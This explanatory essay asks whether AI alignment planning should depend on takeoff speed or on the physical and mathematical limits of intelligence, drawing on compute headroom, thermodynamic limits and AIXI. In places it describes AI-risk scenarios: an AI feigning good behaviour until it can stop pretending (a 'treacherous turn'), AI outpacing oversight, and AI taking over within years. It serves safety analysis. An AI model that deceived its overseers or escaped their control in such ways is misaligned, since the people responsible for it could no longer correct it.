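# Takeoff speed and the ultimate limits of intelligence: which one should alignment strategy depend on?

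## What a ceiling and a takeoff speed are

Forecasts about advanced AI deal with two separate quantities. The ceiling is the highest level of capability that physics, mathematics or the nature of a task allows. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, distinguishes how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get smarter. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, have argued a good deal about takeoff speed, and some think it determines which safety plans make sense.

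Two simple graphs show the difference. Both plot capability upwards and years along the bottom, and the numbers are invented.

In the first graph, two curves show AI systems rising from human level to the same ceiling, six steps higher. One takes one year and the other takes twelve. A developer that releases a new model every six months puts out two models on the fast curve, each three steps above the last. On the slow curve it puts out twenty-four, each a quarter of a step above the last. Both curves end at the same level, so both eventually require equally strong oversight, meaning the checks by which people, or tools they trust, find and correct what an AI system does wrong. The fast curve leaves less time to build that oversight and far fewer chances to correct a mistake.

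In the second graph, both lines climb one step a year, but one stops after two steps and the other after twelve. The lines are identical for the first two years, so nobody watching them could tell which has the higher ceiling, and any deadline in that period is the same on both. After that, a planner on the lower line can keep improving the checks on a machine that no longer changes. A planner on the higher line has to keep up with ten more years of increasingly strong systems, and might do well to ask at the outset whether human reviewers can help check the last of them.

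### Ceilings and headroom

Forecasters usually measure the steps in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, so better algorithms count as more hardware. They count it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three trends: computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one OOM a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. The rate is uncertain, however, and some estimates put the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise the product to 22.5.

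Headroom is the distance between today's level and a ceiling. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in a rough note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), that software alone has about 12 orders of magnitude of headroom, and that better chips and more of them would add to this. Physics sets the outermost bounds, including the Landauer limit (the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature) and the Bremermann limit (the maximum rate at which a given mass can process information).

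Growth in effective compute doesn't translate directly into capability. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, then increasing effective compute tenfold every year produces slow, steady progress. If capability is proportional to effective compute, the same increase makes capability grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between.

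Individual tasks also have ceilings. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a task can leave little room above human performance for two reasons. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no intelligence could do it well, like forecasting the weather in detail much beyond ten days. Even with twelve orders of magnitude more computation, an AI could not beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe. So a claim that AI has "a lot of headroom" needs to specify the task, and we can infer little about one task's ceiling from another's.

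Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans, or large organisations of humans, across nearly all cognitive work. These are quite different standards. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, uses the individual standard and requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues use the organisational standard. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

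Much of the argument about takeoff speed concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion, which compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Genewein and colleagues add that this kind of growth normally slows well before it becomes infinite, so the curve is S-shaped. The curve levels off at a ceiling, which a shortage of chips or money may impose long before the laws of physics do.

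### Takeoff speed needs milestones

Measuring takeoff speed requires defining when takeoff starts and ends. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates timelines from takeoff. Timelines run from today until AI can automate coding or outdo human AI researchers. Takeoff runs from that superhuman researcher to superintelligence and beyond.

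AI Futures Project names the intermediate points. An "automated coder" can replace the entire coding staff of an AI project, and a "superhuman AI researcher" makes its human researchers obsolete. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. With the same expectations about the world, he would have forecast a faster takeoff if he had measured from the superhuman AI researcher, and might well have forecast a slower one if he had measured to an AI that outperforms whole research fields.

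Takeoff in this sense ends at superintelligence. If the ceiling were lower than that, takeoff would never finish and so would have no speed. Anyone who gives a date for the end of takeoff is therefore assuming that the ceiling is high enough. In some of AI Futures Project's simulations, the last stage takes months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls, and superintelligence becomes reachable only with more computing power.

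Takeoff speed can be measured in AI itself or in the world around it. Ajeya Cotra, on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, finds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level) and "superintelligence" too vague to serve as milestones, and proposes measuring physical technology instead. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI had automated all their intellectual work. On the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of technology arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate factories and chip plants before the feedback loop starts, so outsiders see physical signs earlier, but the whole change still takes only years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics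 expect no takeoff by this measure, whatever AI can do in the laboratory.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop that sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They argue that economic change will take decades even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit, because companies have to turn methods into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. They cite electricity, whose benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, once factory owners had rebuilt their plants around production lines.

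Fast progress in AI capability is therefore compatible with slow change in the economy. Economists could see nothing unusual in the output figures while staff at an AI company already worked with systems they could not check. The speed of capability progress matters first for safety planning, because oversight has to keep pace with the systems. The speed of economic change determines how long governments have to adapt labour markets, and it affects how many people notice the progress.

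### Where the emphasis on speed came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the line often leave out that condition. Good gave no dates for the explosion in this passage and no upper bound on intelligence.

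In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long machines take to go from human-level to radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. He defined the rate of improvement as the effort going into the problem divided by "recalcitrance", the problem's resistance to that effort. Past a point he called crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so effort grows with the AI's ability. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* questions his argument and identifies as most controversial the assumption that either crossover is close or a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance will produce explosive growth even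 before it. In later models, much of the dispute is about the returns to research effort (r). Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady if it is 1, and fades if it is below 1.

In August 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* what a safety planner should do with this distinction. They allowed a takeoff to end either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work. They counted days to months as fast and years or decades as slow, so a six-month takeoff is fast on their scale but moderate on Bostrom's.

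They preferred a slow takeoff, mainly because it leaves room for more and better safety work. Researchers in 2014 did not know what form advanced AI would take, so some of their work would not help. During a slow takeoff, later researchers could study the actual systems, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and could bring in hundreds of times as much work as anyone had done before. They also expected competitors to have time to catch up, which would make the outcome less sensitive to a single system going wrong. They present the multipliers as guesses.

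People who can influence how AI develops should push towards slow takeoffs, but technical safety researchers should mostly prepare for fast ones, because so little other work would get done in a fast takeoff that each extra piece would be more valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord show how these aims can conflict, using the example of AI modelled closely on the brain. Such a system would be opaque and hard to control, which is a reason to avoid it if takeoff is going to be fast anyway. But the same opacity might keep it from improving itself quickly, which is a reason to favour it if the choice of design can still affect the speed.

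A reader commenting on the essay pointed out a weakness in the advice to prepare for fast takeoffs. Extra work matters most where it could change the outcome, and if a fast takeoff were close to hopeless, extra work would be unlikely to change it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a related objection about early arrival dates. If advanced AI arrives later, people have more time to gather resources and understand the problem, so work aimed at those scenarios may achieve more. The same reasoning applies fairly well to slow takeoffs.

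Both of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scenarios end with AI far beyond human ability, as in the first of the two graphs. With the ceiling fixed that high, speed is bound to look decisive.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim in dispute is that plans for keeping AI safe depend mostly on takeoff speed. The best argument for it is that a slower takeoff leaves more time to learn. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to settle a series of hard questions faster than human institutions can work, with no time for "slow trial and error". Scott Alexander, explaining on his blog Astral Codex Ten why the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's case for gradual takeoff matters, writes that people would see a slow takeoff coming and could prepare. Cotra traces a wide range of disagreements to takeoff speed, including whether a country with a six-month lead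 in AI could impose its will on everyone else.

However, a six-month lead in AI can be worth centuries of weapons technology, as in her example, only if that much technology remains to be discovered. Her measure, years of progress per calendar year, therefore combines the speed of progress with the amount of progress still possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the rival view that low ceilings make the worry moot. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, on few real-world cognitive tasks. They think trained humans are already near the limit at forecasting political events and at persuading people to act against their own interests, because the remaining error is chance that no intelligence can remove. If so, controlling AI becomes "much more tractable". They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but their low ceilings apply to particular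 tasks, and to AI compared with people who have AI tools of their own. Their view therefore depends on whether those tasks have low ceilings, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the predictions on forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be.

The opposite view holds that ceilings are so high that speed is secondary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, concede on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that progress in AI techniques may stall, which they say would bring "a respite of some sort before superintelligence hits". On this view, a slower takeoff only delays the danger unless people use the extra time to solve alignment or stop development.

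It is uncertain how much policy depends on the dispute. In *The Three AI Pills*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that believing in human-level AI was enough to justify most measures under serious discussion in August 2026, such as safety testing, auditing and transparency. He thinks expecting superintelligence soon matters for measures with real downsides. If he is right, deciding on those measures requires an estimate of the ceiling, but many precautions with smaller downsides can be justified without one.

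### Three planning decisions

We can test the claim on three practical decisions. The simplest is when oversight must be ready. Suppose AI is at human level now and climbs one step a year, and current oversight methods fail on systems three steps above human level. The methods then fail in three years, whether the ceiling is at four steps or forty. If the ceiling is at two steps, they never fail. Under these assumptions, the deadline depends only on speed as long as the ceiling is high enough for the methods to fail. However, if progress slows as AI nears the ceiling, the deadline would be later.

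Developers also have to decide how far to trust iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in small steps so that they can find and fix the faults in one system before releasing the next, stronger one. According to the essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI follows a strategy of this general kind, on the assumption that starting early and progressing gradually is safest. Takeoff speed determines how many rounds of correction developers have time for, while the ceiling determines how much more capable the last system is than the first, and so whether fixes that worked on early systems still work on the last.

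The remaining decision is how much to rely on warning shots, which are harmful but recoverable incidents that reveal a danger before it becomes unrecoverable. Issa Rice's wiki, a set of notes on AI safety debates, contrasts scenarios in which misaligned behaviour appears early with a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. A planner who waits for a warning shot assumes that there will be enough time to act on it before the next system arrives, and that the AI that causes the incident will be too weak to prevent the response.

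## Physical limits on computation and the distance to them

Each of these decisions depends partly on how far the ceiling is above today's systems. The firmest evidence on that distance comes from two physical limits, the Landauer limit and the Bremermann limit. Physicists can calculate both to within a small factor, far more precisely than anyone can estimate most quantities in the takeoff debate. Inferring from these limits how capable AI could become is much harder.

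*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) separates limits on intelligence itself from limits on resources, the current hardware paradigm and the current algorithmic paradigm. Physics is directly relevant to the limits on resources and hardware, but only loosely relevant to those on intelligence and algorithms.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

A bit in a computer is a physical object with two possible states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. Erasing the bit means putting it into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before, so two possible starting states lead to one final state. This can't happen in a closed system, because the laws of motion always take different starting states to different later states. The information about whether the bit held 0 or 1 therefore has to go somewhere else, and in an ordinary computer it goes into the random motion of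 nearby molecules.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing a bit. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and W is the number of states the system could be in. Erasing a bit reduces its W from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T requires them to absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Rolf Landauer of IBM published the principle in 1961, and physicists first measured the heat from a single erasure in 2012.

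Cooling the computer doesn't help much on Earth. Erasure takes a hundredth as much energy at 3 kelvin as at 300, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat up to room temperature, and even a perfect one uses as much energy as the cold computer saves.

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, which proved false. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be recovered from the output, and in principle the operation need not give off any heat. AND takes two bits and returns one. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so AND loses information and must give off heat.

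In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations alone are enough for any computation. One of them, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two, and neither input is lost. A computer built from such gates would have no lower limit on the energy it used per operation. But it would have to store its intermediate results until it could undo them, and run very slowly to bring the heat it gave off close to zero.

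For ordinary, irreversible computers, the limit caps the number of bits a data centre can erase per second. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) expresses this cap in terms of the facility's electrical power, the fraction of that power delivered, and the efficiency of the cooling. If a one-gigawatt data centre delivers 90% of its power and each unit of energy spent on cooling removes four units of heat, at most 720 megawatts is available for computing. The chips can then erase at most 2.5 × 10^29 bits per second.

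### Operations per second in a kilogram of matter

Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a limit on how fast matter can process information. He divided the energy of a mass, mc², by Planck's constant h, which gives 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that other physicists criticised the derivation, partly because Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

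Lloyd's own calculation starts from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy E takes at least a time h/4E to move between two states that a measurement can reliably tell apart. A logical operation requires such a move, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. For a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turns all its mass into usable energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's number. The maximum is the same for any design. Dividing the energy among more logic gates slows each gate in proportion, so the total doesn't change.

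Real laptops are nowhere near these limits, because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to represent one bit. Lloyd warns that we may never reach the limits. But small quantum computers already flip single bits at the maximum speed their energy allows.

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer turns into heat, while Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits concern the energy it contains. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) gives about 3.3 × 10^33 operations per joule as the physical limit to energy efficiency, but this figure comes from the quantum speed limit. Each joule inside the machine would support roughly that many operations every second, without necessarily being used up. The difference between this figure and Landauer's therefore doesn't represent a further gain in energy efficiency.

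None of these limits directly bounds competence, since they don't determine how many operations a task needs. Özkural connects the two in a special case, where a machine with no prior knowledge has to find the program that generates its data by trying out candidates. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles the search. If the whole universe has performed no more than 10^120 operations, an estimate he takes from Lloyd, no such search could have been sure of finding a program longer than about 400 bits, or fifty characters of text. Ten times as much computing would add little more than three bits to that length. A learner that builds on what it already knows can do far better, which is why Özkural stresses incremental learning. The same increase in computing could therefore help hardly at all or a great deal, depending on the algorithm.

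### How much room is left

Forethought's March 2025 note uses the physical limits to estimate how much further AI could progress. It separately estimates the gains from better chips, better software and more chips, and leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

The chip estimate starts from Landauer's limit, rounded to 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. A typical AI operation takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Rounding this to ten bits gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching the limit. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the current kind of chip can achieve only about two of these orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could raise the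 limit.

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic for conventional hardware. An ordinary circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers computes dozens of partial results and discards them. If a practical design had to erase a thousand bits per operation instead of ten, the headroom would shrink by two orders of magnitude.

Forethought estimates how much software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations. OpenAI had not yet built GPT-6, so Forethought assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which implies 10^29 operations of training. If each of those operations is equivalent to one in a brain, people learn about five orders of magnitude more efficiently than the model would. Learning could be more efficient still, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, much of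 what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Tom Davidson and Houlden estimated that these factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Energy limits the last part, the number of chips. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, or 0.1–0.3% of the total. AI's share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together these would increase the energy available to AI about 300,000-fold, or roughly 5 OOMs. Capturing all the sun's output would add about 9 more OOMs.

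Software and chip technology together give about 18 orders of magnitude. Adding chip production on Earth gives about 23, and using all the sun's energy gives about 32.

The software figure is the weakest of these and also the most important for a fast takeoff, because software can improve without new factories. It isn't based on any law of physics. The brain is a working example for the first five OOMs, although their number depends on a guess about GPT-6. If the note had assumed a training run a hundred times smaller, the gap would have been three OOMs. The other 4 to 10 have no such example and are based largely on the opinions of people with relevant expertise.

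At the midpoint, twelve OOMs below 10^29, the limit is 10^17 operations, which would take 10,000 joules at the efficiency of a 2025 chip. An AI at that limit would learn what a person learns in a lifetime with the energy an electric kettle uses in five seconds. No known law of physics rules this out, but that is weak evidence that it's possible.

The energy part is much firmer, since it is mostly arithmetic about sunlight and electricity. We can use it to estimate how many chips the energy could run, but not how long they would take to build. Someone who rejects the software estimate can still accept more than ten OOMs of headroom from chips and energy on Earth, but most of that depends on new chip technology and an enormous amount of construction.

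### What a gigawatt could do

A large modern data centre might draw a gigawatt, which is a billion joules per second. At 10^13 operations per joule, it performs 10^22 operations per second, so the 10^24 operations of a human lifetime's learning take it 100 seconds. At the limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, the same power would allow 3 × 10^28 operations per second, which is the learning of 30,000 lifetimes every second.

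This doesn't mean that such a data centre could produce an educated adult every 100 seconds, because how much a system learns from an operation depends on its algorithm and data, and a faster chip improves neither. The training run that Forethought assumed for GPT-6 would contain as many operations as 100,000 lifetimes of human learning, and would take the same data centre 116 days. Some learning also depends on real-world results that faster computation can't speed up, such as those of a six-month drug trial.

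Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring learning efficiency by the bits of structure about a specified environment that a system stores per joule it uses. A second measure counts bits of control per joule. For example, a robot that can reliably steer itself into any of eight distinguishable situations has three bits of control. Under suitable conditions, Landauer's limit gives a benchmark for learning of about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule, and the benchmark for control is roughly the same.

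Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a system with a supply of blank memory can copy any amount of information into it while giving off as little heat as one likes, because the copying is reversible and Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it. But somebody has to blank the memory first, and copying with almost no heat takes an almost unlimited time. An experimenter who doesn't count the energy used to prepare the memory could report a machine that appears to beat the benchmark. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask anyone publishing such figures to state which energy flows they counted, what resets the memory, and how long the run took.

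The worked example compares two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of text). The larger model predicts text better, so it could compress text to 2.98 bits per token, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. Over a test text of a billion tokens, this saves about 450 million bits. Training the larger model took about 4.4 billion more joules, so each extra joule saved roughly 0.1 bits.

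That is more than 21 OOMs below the benchmark, but the difference doesn't measure how much systems could improve, because the saving grows with the length of the test text. With ten billion tokens, the same two models would score 1 bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the number depends on such conventions and recommend it for comparing systems under the same rules. They also find that the gain from each additional joule falls as training runs grow. They attribute this to the algorithms and to engineering losses, because today's systems are much too far from the thermodynamic limit for it to be the cause.

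Their example also shows how uncertain the starting point is. They assume that training achieves 2.5 × 10^11 operations per joule, a fortieth of Forethought's figure. Older chips, more precise arithmetic and time that chips spend waiting for data probably explain much of the difference. With the lower figure, the gigawatt data centre takes just over an hour to perform one lifetime's worth of operations, and the headroom in chips is about 8 OOMs.

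### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is about as efficient as physics allows, AI that matches it may have little room for better hardware. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits, he reasons, hardware could improve by about that much after AI reached human level. That improvement would take perhaps two decades at the usual rate, but an intelligence explosion could make it happen much faster. If the brain is near the limits, reaching human level would use up most of the available improvement, and takeoff would be slower. In this argument the physical limits determine takeoff speed, so anyone who accepts it can't treat the two as separate questions.

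By Forethought's figures, the brain is far less efficient than the physical limit allows. Performing 10^24 operations over about thirty years works out to about 10^15 per second. At 20 watts, the brain would then perform about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is five times as many as a 2025 chip, but nearly six orders of magnitude below the limit derived from Landauer's principle.

Cannell thinks that limit is far too generous. He says kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts, applies only to a switch that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time, and that a reliable switch needs around 1 electronvolt. Sending a bit along an ordinary wire also uses energy for every nanometre it travels. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt for this, close to what biologists think it uses. Synapses, the connections between neurons, work with varying quantities rather than zeros and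 ones, and he estimates that a multiplication at 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. He concludes that the brain, given its size, is within about one OOM of the thermodynamic limit. Graphics chips with similar throughput use about thirty times more energy and are only one or two OOMs from their limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies directly to Cannell. It accepts that a reliable bit may need more energy to hold it in place, but points out that a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require a computer to multiply with noisy analogue signals, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take less than 0.32 electronvolts. There is no minimum energy for moving a bit either. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting or optical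 connections could avoid much of the loss in wires. Cannell's limits may be real engineering obstacles, but they aren't thermodynamic ones, and a future inventor might get round them.

Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He added that reversible computers may never be practical at room temperature and that almost nobody is working on them.

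The reply is right about thermodynamics, but Cannell may well be right about the chips that engineers can build in the near future. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* attributes to him an estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts per 8-bit multiplication, or roughly 10^15 operations per joule. That is two OOMs above a 2025 chip, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the current kind of chip. The other four or so OOMs in the chip estimate depend on designs that nobody has yet made practical.

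Cannell's figures, even if correct, don't imply a slow takeoff. He was mainly arguing against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable on its existing hardware. One participant in the discussion objected that better code doesn't require more efficient hardware. Cannell also argues that the brain's software is efficient, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative". A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also doubted that takeoff has to wait for hardware as efficient as the brain, and proposed a model that starts from algorithms as capable as the brain's.

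AI developers can also build more machines. According to a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, if each human-level AI needed 20 kilowatts, a thousand times what a brain uses, the world's entire power output of just under 5 terawatts would run about 250 million of them. The commenter identifies the production of graphics chips as a much nearer bottleneck than energy. Cannell similarly replied to suggestions of simply building more chips that this takes time and money. That is a reasonable argument for a slower takeoff, but it depends on how fast factories can expand and has little to do with the brain's efficiency.

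### Arguments from energy use

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) make a bolder argument in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would need more power than civilisation can supply. They base their estimate on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kilowatts, which scales up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. The simulation also ran much more slowly than real tissue, so they raise the figure further and conclude that the brain is 2.7 × 10^14 times more efficient than computers.

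They then multiply the brain's 12 watts by this ratio, by the 8 million brains that they think represent humanity's collective planning, and by three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. This gives nearly 8 × 10^22 watts. A more optimistic version, in which the AI has to beat only one person and an emulation needs a thousandth of the power of a detailed simulation, gives 10^13 watts, which is still about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

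Stiefel and Coggan's calculation contains two errors. Simulating one second of brain activity took about eight hours, a slowdown of roughly 30,000, but they multiply by 300,000. They also use 9 × 10^8 as the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts, but it is about 2 × 10^8. Correcting both errors lowers the results by a factor of about forty. The optimistic case falls to around 230 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity, which is huge but not impossible.

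The deeper problem is that the argument assumes an AI must perform as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. By that reasoning, a machine would need gigawatts for more than three days to multiply two numbers that a person can multiply in ten seconds, yet a solar-powered pocket calculator can do it. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They argue that success at narrow tasks doesn't count because neurons are very complicated and general intelligence has no shortcuts. But the dispute is over whether intelligence needs all that complexity, and they can't settle it by measuring how much computation it takes to simulate neurons. They also accept that superintelligence is possible in principle, so their "hard limit" is a claim about present-day chips.

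A more modest version of the argument holds that energy needs would slow takeoff but not prevent it. In one online exchange, a commenter called Landauer's limit a firebreak against fast takeoff. The argument assumes that computers remain irreversible and that AI keeps improving along known scaling laws, in which each gain in performance takes a large increase in computation. A slightly superhuman AI would then need far more energy to become much smarter, and acquiring that energy would take years. The commenter still thought that AI could take over the world within several years.

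Another participant answered that the physical limits are too far away to matter. The fastest supercomputers at the time performed about 10^18 operations per second, and even if only twenty more orders of magnitude were available, nobody could name something an AI could do with thirty but not with twenty. People would still face an intelligence explosion if the limits stretched it from a day to a week. Others added that a scaling law describes a particular training method, and that an AI might improve itself by finding a better one.

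The difference between a day and a week would change little for oversight, since nobody could design, test and install new checks in either, but a delay of years would change a great deal. However, the first commenter gets a delay of years from the fixed scaling law and the time it takes to build power stations. Even if chips are only one or two orders of magnitude from their limit, as Cannell estimates, software can improve without more power, so an AI might still gain a lot before Landauer's limit stopped it. Shortages of chips and electricity can slow progress at any distance from that limit, so a planner who hopes for a slow takeoff would do better to study those shortages.

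## Mathematical limits on what any intelligence can do

Some limits would remain even if chips and electricity were free. No program can solve certain problems, and a program that can learn to predict very complicated things can't be very simple. Other problems are solvable in principle, but any program would need more steps than it could ever carry out. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits and only conjectured others, and in October 2026 AI systems disproved one of the best-known conjectures.

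### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop when run on that input. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when run on its own text. The second program then loops for ever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Run on its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so the checker can't exist.

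The same proof rules out a perfect safety checker. Someone could take any harmless program and add a forbidden action, such as deleting a hospital's records, as its last step. The new program performs the action only if the original one finishes, so a checker that could always predict forbidden actions would also solve the halting problem. This limit applies to short scripts as much as to superintelligence, at any takeoff speed. Developers can still restrict themselves to kinds of programs they know how to check.

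A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle one could wait to see which. But even a thousand bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states.

Genewein and colleagues treat an uncomputable agent called AIXI, devised by their co-author Marcus Hutter, as the endpoint of machine intelligence. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings behave and what they reward. The initial weight of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI updates the weights after every observation and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because exploring has a high expected reward whenever the information is likely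 to be useful later.

The Legg-Hutter score measures an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. No agent can beat AIXI on this average, though an algorithm designed for one benchmark may beat it on that benchmark. Nobody can build AIXI, because calculating its weights exactly would require solving the halting problem. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computation, but for brute-force versions, the computation needed for each equal gain grows very rapidly.

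AIXI is an upper limit on intelligence in a strict mathematical sense, but nobody can measure how far below it a present-day model is, because the score AIXI maximizes is uncomputable, as is AIXI itself. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of hypotheses, and that choice may matter in practice.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI towards this endpoint. Developers could keep scaling up computation, data and models, or they could find a new kind of algorithm. Many human-level AIs could form a superintelligent collective. AI could also improve itself recursively. All four could happen at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

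Of the possible routes to more capable AI, only scaling has a track record to extrapolate from. But just giving a brute-force search more computation fails on almost every serious problem, including chess, and most of the gains come from searching more efficiently. New algorithms are hard to predict, researchers understand little about how abilities emerge in large collectives, and recursive self-improvement could explode, fade quickly or do something in between. AIXI doesn't resolve any of these uncertainties, so forecasters could agree about the limits of intelligence and still disagree by decades about when AI will approach them.

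### How complex a general predictor must be

AIXI has a short mathematical definition, but in 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-authored *From AGI to ASI*, proved that no computable program is both nearly as general and nearly as simple.

Legg's theorem concerns programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones one bit at a time and predict the next bit. Such a predictor has learned the sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The algorithmic complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that any computable predictor that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n − c, where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on n.

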